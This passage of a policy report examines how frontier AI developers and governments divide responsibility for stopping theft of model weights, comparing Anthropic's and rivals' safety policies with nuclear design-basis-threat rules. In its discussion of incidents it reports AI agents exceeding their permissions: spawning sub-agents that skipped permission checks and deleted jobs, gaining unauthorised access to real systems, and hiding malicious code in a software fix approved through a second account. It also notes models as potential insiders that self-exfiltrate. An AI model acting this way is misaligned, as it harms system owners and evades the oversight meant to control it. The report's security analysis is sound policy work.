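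A fixed requirement to defend against OC3 would then become harder to meet each year. American nuclear regulators had a similar problem when vehicle bombs became a realistic danger, and they added such bombs to the DBT. RAND warned in 2024 that its estimates of what attackers could do might change substantially. A regulator that used the scale would need to revise the abilities it assumed at each grade, perhaps more often than every 12 to 18 months, the interval the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests for DBTs.

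Defenders can use AI too, and a frontier developer may have a better model than its attackers. The developer can use that model to search its own software for flaws and repair them before attackers find them. This helps most against hacking and much less against a bribed engineer.

The model itself may be a threat. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model as a kind of insider if it tries to sabotage research or copy its own weights to another computer. Their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat, although a hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model is sending it.

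### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that developers can protect weights even from the most capable states. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he also fairly presents the opposing view, that such protection is either impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

They argue that security can make a company less competitive and, at the extreme, destroy the lead it was supposed to protect. Writing in early 2025, Brundage thought that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. Restricting access means that fewer people can work on a problem, and researchers may leave for a company with fewer rules. Requiring government security clearances would exclude many of the foreign citizens on whom American developers depend.

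How long a developer keeps its lead depends heavily on how much security slows its research. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed. If security slows the company's research by half, the rival catches up in six months. If it slows research by 10%, catching up takes two and a half years. A successful theft could remove the lead in a day. Ladish guessed, without claiming much confidence, that SL5 might take a third of a developer's total budget, but money spent on security does not translate directly into lost research time.

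Brundage replies that developers need not protect everything. Weights are large, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, so a well-designed system can let people use a model without letting the file out. He compares weights to the secret keys behind secure internet connections, which companies use constantly and routinely protect from theft. He also thinks that governments and companies could lower the cost by sharing research, and that developers should save the strictest measures for their most sensitive models.

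The comparison with keys is encouraging but incomplete. A device that holds a secret key performs a few simple operations, so engineers can examine it thoroughly, but a frontier model runs on thousands of complicated chips with software that its developers keep changing. Brundage's point about size is stronger, since a key could leak in a fraction of a second through a connection that would take years to carry a large model.

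He is less hopeful about protecting research methods, which an employee can remember and pass on in a sentence or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that methods are harder to contain than weights, and point out that a thief can use one to improve several generations of models. A state with enough chips and engineers might therefore catch up without stealing any weights. It would still have to train the model, which takes time and money that stealing the weights would save.

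The argument that protecting weights is too burdensome is stronger than the argument that it is impossible. The data-limit calculation supports limiting outgoing data as a plausible way to stop a large file from leaving over a network, at least for a model with few users. Nobody has published good measurements of how much SL5 would slow a research team. A developer could start to measure this by moving one team's work into an enclave for three months and comparing its progress with that of a similar team outside.

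## Which attackers AI developers have agreed to defend against

Nobody gives AI developers a design basis threat (DBT), so each company decides which attackers it will try to stop from stealing its model weights. It publishes some of its reasoning in a safety policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the most detailed lists of attackers. It has narrowed the list since its first policy in 2023, and its reason for leaving out foreign states has changed.

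### The attackers on Anthropic's list

Anthropic built its early policies on conditional promises. If a model became capable enough, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the stricter set is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its security standard divides attackers as follows:

| Covered | Left out |
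|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State programmes that target Anthropic in particular, for instance with new methods of attack or a recruited insider |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| Corporate spies | Employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
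| Other employees | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard applied to any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had either capability, it had to act as though the model did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of the standard, for Claude Opus 4.

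To keep the promise, Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees for security and related work. If it could not meet the standard, even with temporary measures, it would delete the model's weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable.

Anthropic's list depends more on what attackers can do than on who they are. It covers a foreign agency that sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of companies, but not one that spends six months studying Anthropic's network. American nuclear regulators set their limit in a similar way. Anthropic's cut-off is close to OC3, RAND's grade for attackers such as crime syndicates. The one large difference is that RAND includes disloyal employees in that grade, while Anthropic excludes the employees with the best opportunity to steal.

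### Insiders with access to the weights

Until May 2025, the only employees Anthropic explicitly excluded from the attackers it agreed to defend against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that month, excluded everyone with access to systems that process the weights, whether or not a foreign state had recruited them. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model in the same month.

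Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for that change in its list of revisions. A model that helps amateurs make weapons is dangerous when large numbers of people use it without safeguards. This is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for every user than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. A model that can do a researcher's work is dangerous because it might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

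The argument about amateurs is incomplete, because the small number of people who could steal the weights makes theft less likely but no less harmful. A single employee could publish the weights online, and anyone who downloaded them could then remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic can fix a trick that defeats its safeguards, but it cannot recall published weights.

The definition also leaves unclear whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff may be able to reach the machines that run it. If those staff count as insiders with access, Anthropic's standard does not cover attacks by people the company did not hire and cannot dismiss. If they count as corporate spies, Anthropic has promised to protect its weights from people who control the hardware, which is very hard to do.

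### Two reasons for leaving out states

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for some defence against state-level attackers at ASL-3. By 2025 Anthropic had excluded targeted state operations from the ASL-3 standard because it expected further tests to show that the model would not meaningfully help those attackers do harm. A model that can help an undergraduate make a weapon adds little to what a government's own weapons scientists can already do.

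This resembles the screening of attackers for a nuclear DBT. Anthropic also promised to apply at least ASL-4 to any model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI development. The security half of ASL-4 "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", although Anthropic had not yet said what it would involve.

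In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving out states and insiders with access to the weights. Defending against them, it said, required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The company repeated the exclusion in its next Risk Report, in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that document on ai.rud.is, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

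The two reasons have different implications. If a state would gain nothing dangerous from the weights, nobody needs to stop it from stealing them. But if the company cannot stop the state, the danger remains and somebody else has to deal with it.

The original reason has also weakened as models have become better at hacking. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, to invited users. It sells Fable 5 to the public with additional filters that block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights. The filters are separate programs, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run them without the filters and would then have Mythos 5.

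Leading intelligence agencies already employ excellent hackers, but a stolen model could let them run many more operations, and a smaller state might gain hacking abilities it never had. Under Anthropic's policy, a model's hacking ability is not among the capabilities that trigger stronger protection. In 2025 the company listed it as a subject for further study.

One objection is that theft matters less if anyone can download an equally good model. The blogger thinks GLM 5.3, whose weights are public, is as capable as Mythos 5, but offers no measurements. If the two were equally capable, the objection would be sound, and it would apply to theft by criminals as much as to theft by states.

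### What one company says it cannot promise

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, as version 3.0. Since then it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table shows the parts of version 3.4 that bear most on theft:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
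| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3, for more kinds of misuse | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all important AI development work | Roughly SL4, with controls on every insider up to the chief executive |

SL4 should stop a standard operation by an intelligence agency. It appears only in the right-hand column, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations there that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched security research projects to find ways of stopping "the world's best-resourced attackers", but starting research is a much smaller commitment than reaching a level of defence.

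The company argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful developer paused to improve its protection, less careful ones would carry on, and those with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development.

As an invented example of how this applies to theft, suppose five developers have equally good models, and each independently has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 67%. If one developer spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only to 60%, because a state can still steal a model of the same quality from one of the others.

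The argument is much weaker for a developer whose model is clearly the best. The state then wants that model in particular, and the chance of losing it falls from 20% to 2%. Anthropic may be in this position. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter review of the August document, describes a model that Anthropic keeps for internal use as probably the best in the world.

Anthropic has separately promised to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise also depends on Anthropic knowing how far its rivals have got, which they have reason to conceal.

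The argument is also a better explanation for not pausing than for not promising stronger security, because a developer can build isolated rooms and restrict access while it continues training. When Anthropic explained the rewrite, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach. But Anthropic itself recommends SL4, which RAND did not describe as impossible.

Anthropic's recommendation depends on politics, because it would set the required security by the strongest plausible attackers not bound by credible industry-wide safety rules. Those bound by the rules would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This would save a great deal of money if the rules worked, but a government can accept common safety rules and still spy on foreign companies.

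### Who checks

Anthropic's executives judge whether its protection is good enough. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting decisions about models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to oversee its public mission.

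An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version also omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and would see everything the law allows. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has examined one part of the February report, the section on AI systems that do research, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

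Anthropic also promises that outsiders will review, roughly once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. The review will not judge the results, so a company could pass it while a foreign agency was copying its files. Version 2.2 came closer to testing the defences, because it called for plans to audit the security programme. Anthropic expected these to include regular independent tests by skilled attackers, with the findings going to its own management.

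The August report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has redacted its reservations about six of the ten without saying which six. Nuclear operators also hide their weaknesses from thieves, but their regulator reads the full security plan.

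Two incidents in the August report show why an inspector would be useful. In one, an employee whose AI use was not logged set an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had disappeared, not because its monitoring had raised an alarm.

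In the other incident, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It ended their access within 90 minutes, but the models had been exposed for weeks. Nobody took any weights, but a company that depends on a tip to discover contractors misusing its models might take a long time to discover a professional spy.

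### After the incidents of summer 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews several incidents from tests of the company's models' hacking abilities. In three, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In another, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The models attacked outsiders in these incidents, and nobody stole a model.

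The August Risk Report appeared two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, and it left the list of excluded attackers unchanged. But the report formally covers only the period up to 15 July, so it is weak evidence of what the company concluded from the incidents.

In the British test, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. One agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to public software, then used a second account to approve it. These results matter for Anthropic's standard, which leaves out about ten non-state groups because they can develop new attacks of their own. As AI increases the number of such groups, the standard will cover a smaller share of the attackers a company is likely to face.

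Anthropic expects the defence to become harder for other reasons. It is adding computers at many providers, some with less mature security than others. It is also restricting the legitimate routes to its models' abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly and taking measures against copying a model by training another on its answers. As those routes become harder to use, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

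### The other large developers

Four of Anthropic's American competitors set out their commitments in 2025: OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta in its Frontier AI Framework (February) and xAI in its Risk Management Framework (August). Companies revise such policies often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

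| Developer | Attackers or level of defence | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kinds of security control, with no fixed list of attackers | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 for help with weapons or hacking, SL3 or SL4 for speeding up or automating AI research | Its "critical capability levels" |
| Meta | Protection from hacking as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe |
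| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | No capability trigger for this commitment |

Of the four, only Google DeepMind has a policy that points to a defence against intelligence agencies. It offers its security levels as recommendations for the field, and warns that one company's security measures are worth much less if others do not adopt them. Anthropic's position is similar. xAI's policy implicitly excludes states from the attackers it covers. Meta's policy allows cost to limit the defence, but Meta does not say which attackers would then get through.

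One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that engineers can check whether a control exists. But outsiders can't tell from a list of controls which attackers they should defeat, so it is hard to say afterwards that the company failed. OpenAI promised in 2025 that for the next level up, "Critical" capabilities, it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. At all four companies, executives make the final decision, usually with advice from an internal safety group.

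### Publishing a plan and defeating an attacker

European law has come closest to making developers specify which attackers they must defend against. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

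Under the code, a developer must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". It must then put in place measures that meet the goal. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

The code does not name states, so it covers them only as "other expected threat actors". A developer that publicly discusses the growing incentive for theft would find it hard to argue that it does not expect attacks by states. The code also names insiders, without exempting those with the best access. Anthropic's ASL-3 list would fit this requirement poorly. But the company says it uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its policy, so the list may not be its European security goal.

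California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027.

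These American laws make a voluntary plan binding, but the developer still writes it. Suppose a company publishes a framework that covers criminals but leaves out foreign states. The company breaks the law if it fails to install the defences it described, but it may have complied fully if it installs them all and a foreign agency still steals the weights. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

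A nuclear operator must instead be able to defeat the attackers in the DBT, and a regulator can find that its guards would lose even if every fence and camera in the security plan is in place. The European code falls in between, because a signatory must meet a goal but chooses how strong the attackers in that goal are.

### When the defender chooses the threat

A developer that chooses which attackers to defend against is doing a job that the government does in nuclear security, and it is badly placed to do some of that job. It cannot see most of the secret intelligence about which agencies are trying to steal weights, or how. It also pays for the defences, so it saves money by leaving an attacker out. Nuclear operators have the same incentive and can comment on a draft design basis threat (DBT), but the government issues the final version.

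Critics of the companies' policies doubt that self-chosen limits will hold when they become inconvenient. thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them in response to a pending event. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their rules miss, and says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good release decisions so far.

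Such critics worry about cases like the May 2025 change to the insider exclusion, when Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons, and American regulators have never explained as openly how they chose the number of attackers in their DBT.

Anthropic's openness about leaving foreign intelligence agencies off its list is valuable, because a developer that listed them without being able to stop them would mislead its customers and the government. The admission does little to weaken security, since an agency planning to steal model weights will study the company's defences anyway.

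But a developer's admission that state attackers are out of scope gives no police force or intelligence agency a legal duty to stop them, and no official has to reply. No government has agreed to take responsibility for the attacks the developer excludes. In nuclear security, by contrast, a government that sets the DBT at six attackers accepts the main responsibility for stopping twenty, even if it then prepares badly.

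## What governments do against theft of model weights

Most frontier developers are in the United States, whose agencies can warn a company about foreign spies, investigate a theft and act against attackers abroad. The agencies decide when to give this help, and they have given much of it to defence contractors and power companies rather than AI developers. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

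### Known thefts and leaks

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 he pasted confidential material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He was secretly working for Chinese companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was there.

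Google became suspicious in December 2023, 19 months after the copying began, and the FBI searched Ding's home the following month. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government) and seven counts of trade secret theft.

Ding took descriptions of the chips, networks and software in Google's data centres, not model weights. He pasted material into a notes program, which would not work for two terabytes of weights. His case is therefore good evidence of how people steal research secrets, but weaker evidence of how they would steal weights.

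In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and stole details of the company's technology, the New York Times reported the next year. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, so they did not tell the FBI. They may have been right, but the FBI had no chance to compare the intrusion with others it knew about.

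Weights have leaked by simpler routes. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked an older Mistral model.

No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a developer might not notice the copying or might not disclose it.

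### Copying a model through its answers

American officials have been much more vocal about distillation, another way to take a model's abilities, than about weight theft. In distillation, a company sends a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model may imitate many of the original's abilities, but it has different weights, and the company does not have to break into the developer's network. An isolated weight enclave would not prevent this, because the developer sells the answers. The developer has to recognise and block suspicious accounts.

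In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about such campaigns with AI companies and to consider penalties, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint warning. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and advises on computer security, and CISA helps civilian bodies and companies defend their networks. In the warning, the agencies named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

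According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies also said the companies hid by using a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", that let customers get around geographical restrictions. The agencies advised developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they found, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

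The joint warning is the clearest public evidence that American intelligence agencies will collect information for AI developers and turn it into practical advice. But the campaigns had begun by late 2024, almost two years earlier, and Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February 2026. The agencies may have warned developers privately before then.

### Warnings about spies

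A warning about a planned theft of weights would be harder to share. Suppose the NSA overhears a foreign agency discussing an engineer it has recruited at an AI company. If the NSA names the engineer, the company will dismiss him, and the foreign agency may realise that someone is listening. The NSA could then lose a source that might have revealed ten other operations. If the NSA only advises the company to review access to its weights, it protects the source but tells the company almost nothing.

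A 2013 executive order requires officials to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to particular targets and to send the reports to those targets. Officials must also protect their sources, so the order does not guarantee that a developer will hear about every threat in time.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would let the NSA share intelligence with AI developers in a three-year trial. The agency could remove details that reveal sources, or give fuller versions of the intelligence to company employees with security clearances. The companies could use the information only against malicious foreign activity.

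The trial would cover only developers that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. That makes secrets easier to protect, because these companies are more likely to have staff with security clearances. But thieves choose a model for what it can do, and the trial would leave out a developer with an excellent model and no government contract.

Congress has already given the NSA a more general task. Section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, in force since December 2025, requires the agency to publish guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The NSA must identify weaknesses specific to AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help a foreign state most, and ways to detect and recover from an attack. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security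 guidance")* (2025).

Section 6601 sets no deadline, and the NSA may issue the guidance in classified form, so outsiders might not see it. Guidance can help a developer decide how to build an enclave, but it can't replace a warning that a particular job applicant is a spy.

### Who watches the network

American intelligence agencies do not routinely monitor private companies' networks. The NSA collects intelligence on foreigners abroad, and the law restricts what it may collect inside the United States. Attackers exploit this by renting American servers, which make their traffic look domestic.

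In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software from SolarWinds, an American company. The update began to circulate in March. FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, discovered the operation in December. The American government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service the following April.

A thief with nine months inside a developer's network would have time to send out 14 copies of a two-terabyte model, even if outgoing data were limited to 10 megabits per second. The four months it took to attribute the attack would delay any retaliation, but would make no difference to a developer whose weights had already been stolen.

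Despite the limits on monitoring, the FBI can watch a network with a court order, and federal wiretap law lets the owner of a computer invite investigators to intercept an intruder's communications. CISA's CyberSentry programme monitors the networks of critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. It is not publicly known whether any AI developer has asked for similar help. Developers have reason to hesitate, since a badly placed sensor could expose their customers' conversations to the government.

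### Vetting staff

Nuclear operators get more help with vetting. Federal law entitles and requires American nuclear power plants to fingerprint anyone with unescorted access for an FBI criminal record check, though this check would not reveal a well-prepared foreign agent.

AI developers have no equivalent scheme for the people who can access their weights. The government investigates an employee for a security clearance only if that person needs access to classified information, usually for a government contract. The staff who maintain the servers holding a developer's best model may therefore be uncleared, even if its staff on a military project are cleared. British vetting also requires a government sponsor, although the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on screening their own employees.

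The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025, would address the problem through advice. According to MeriTalk, the Senate version would have the NSA recommend ways to reduce insider threats, including personnel vetting. The NSA would not do the vetting itself, and its recommendations would not give companies access to intelligence files.

### Testing defences

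The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main American body that tests frontier models, and it works with developers under voluntary agreements. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of that computer during a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

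This shows that government testers can find faults a leading developer has missed. But CAISI was testing a product, whereas a tester trying to steal the weights behind it would have to attack the company's staff, suppliers and buildings as well as its software. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models and their safeguards with developers' cooperation.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 extends this voluntary approach. It lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the final order rules out mandatory licensing. Officials could use early access to learn how dangerous a stolen model would be without ever inspecting the servers where the developer keeps it.

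The Senate's intelligence bill would add an NSA test-bed where researchers could examine companies' models before release, again only with the companies' consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a mock attack on a nuclear power plant, but neither CAISI nor the NSA can order one on a private AI developer.

Governments can require such tests for computer systems as well as for armed guards. An EU law that has applied since January 2025 requires the most important banks to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, generally every three years, based on intelligence about real attackers. EU law requires no corresponding test for AI developers.

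### Responding to an intrusion

A 2016 presidential directive divides responsibility for the American response to a serious cyber attack. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps the victim repair its systems, and the company remains in charge of its own network. This arrangement is sensible because the company's engineers can disconnect a server long before an official arrives. It also avoids the divided command that worried nuclear regulators.

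The company has no right to this help, however. The law lets CISA decide whether to assist, and a company cannot challenge a refusal in court. In a month with several large attacks, CISA could lawfully send its staff to a hospital chain or a water company instead of an AI developer.

EU law comes closer to requiring governments to respond. When a cloud or data centre company reports a serious incident under the NIS 2 Directive, the national response team or another authority must reply, within 24 hours where possible, and the response team must give technical support if the company asks for it. That would help a developer whose weights are in such a data centre, but the support comes after an intrusion, and the directive does not guarantee that the defence will succeed.

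Officials can respond to a theft only if they hear about it. A Senate bill, S. 4656, covers theft of model weights, among other incidents, at companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. In OpenAI's 2023 case, the company alone decided whether to tell the FBI.

### Acting against attackers abroad

A developer that traces its stolen weights to a rented server overseas cannot legally log in and delete them, even if it finds the password. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing other people's computers without authorisation and makes no exception for victims of theft. British law has a similar prohibition, and the country where the server is located probably does too.

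Supporters of private counterattacks argue that the government is too slow and that a company already has the evidence it needs. Bills in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some counterattacks, but neither passed. The main objection is that attackers often work through other victims' computers. The server a company strikes might belong to a hospital, and damaging it could harm patients or start a dispute between governments.

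The ban probably does little to stop developers from protecting their weights. They can legally cut their own connection, which can stop a theft in progress. Deleting a stolen copy afterwards achieves nothing if the thief has made another.

Governments can act against attackers in ways that companies cannot. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, is allowed to disrupt foreign networks, and a 2018 law specifically allows it to act against sustained campaigns of cyber attacks by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The FBI has obtained court orders to remove Chinese malware from thousands of American computers. Britain has a National Cyber Force, and the EU can impose sanctions for cyber attacks. None of these bodies has publicly described an operation to protect an AI developer's weights, but they would have good reason to keep one secret.

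The Senate bill would also bar intelligence agencies from supporting a private group's offensive cyber operation unless the group was working for them under their supervision or the president had authorised the operation. The government would keep the decision, but a company could still act with official permission.

### Punishing the thief

Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison in the United States. A 2023 British law allows up to 14 years for obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power. These penalties may deter an engineer who lives in either country, but they matter much less to an intelligence officer who stays in China or Russia.

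Prosecutors can sometimes bring a foreign intelligence officer to trial. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, who worked for China's Ministry of State Security, was cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. The FBI found out and alerted the company. GE and the engineer cooperated, with the engineer staying in contact until Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him in April 2018. Belgian police arrested Xu, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years. The United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

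In Xu's case the government did much of what an AI developer would want. It detected a foreign spy, warned the target company, and worked with the company to catch the spy. But this depended on the FBI learning of the approach, and it protected only one company from one officer. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 operations a year.

The Senate bill would make prosecution easier by counting any organisation based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of a foreign government in economic espionage cases. Prosecutors in a case like Ding's might no longer have to prove that a private start-up served the state. The bill would also make it a crime to send trade secrets abroad without permission, whoever receives them.

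### Enacted, proposed and voluntary

Much of American policy on model weights is in the annual defence authorisation act (NDAA) and the intelligence bill that Congress usually attaches to it.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 NDAA, section 6601 | Enacted | NSA guidance against theft by states |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1512 | Enacted | Security policy for the Defense Department's own AI |
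| 2026 NDAA, section 1513 | Enacted | Security framework for AI the department buys |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Proposed | Fuller NSA advice, called a "playbook" in the House version |
| Senate intelligence bill for 2027 | Proposed | Trial of intelligence sharing, wider espionage offences |
| House intelligence bill for 2027 | Proposed | Larger role for the NSA's AI Security Center |
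| House NDAA for 2027 | Passed by the House only | Reporting of incidents involving the department's AI |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | Government access to some models before release |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls and outside auditors |

Section 1513 affects companies most directly, because the Defense Department must put the framework into its contracts. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) says the framework must cover insider threats as well as technical attacks. Mondaq expects the framework to apply to contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department.

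Contract terms give the government influence over companies that want its business, but they may not protect every copy of a model. If a developer sells the same model to the military and the public, a thief can steal the copy that serves the public if the military one is too well defended. The terms would have to cover the weights wherever the developer keeps them.

The 2027 measures may never become law in their present form. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), lawyers writing in mid-November called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, like any other bill, will lapse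 if Congress has not passed it when the new members take their seats in January 2027.

### Whether any government has accepted the duty

The state has the main responsibility for dealing with attacks on a nuclear site that exceed the design basis threat. No government appears to have accepted a comparable duty to stop foreign states from stealing model weights.

The nearest American statement is in President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which made it government policy to protect the AI industry's intellectual property from foreign intelligence threats and to help companies where necessary. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave companies more of the work, directing agencies to collaborate with developers so that companies could protect their own innovations. Neither document specified which attackers the government would stop or assigned an agency to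 stop them.

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and promised their operators priority access to its security agencies. This would help protect weights held there, but operators remain responsible for their own defences. The EU has even less scope to take on that responsibility, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

The House version of the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act dealt most directly with the question of when the government should step in. It would have required the NSA to identify the levels of security, if any, that require substantial government involvement, according to Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly advises states to decide where an operator's capabilities run out. Section 6601, which Congress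 did enact, requires the NSA to advise companies on defending themselves against foreign states, but not to say at what point they would need the government to take over.

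## Ways to divide the duty between developers and governments

A government that wanted to take responsibility for stopping foreign states from stealing model weights could copy the nuclear arrangement by telling developers which attackers they must defeat and accepting the main duty to stop stronger ones. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold likens AI developers to private nuclear facilities (Arnold, 2025, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*). But copying a file differs greatly from storming a power plant, which affects what a government would have to promise.

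### How far the nuclear comparison holds

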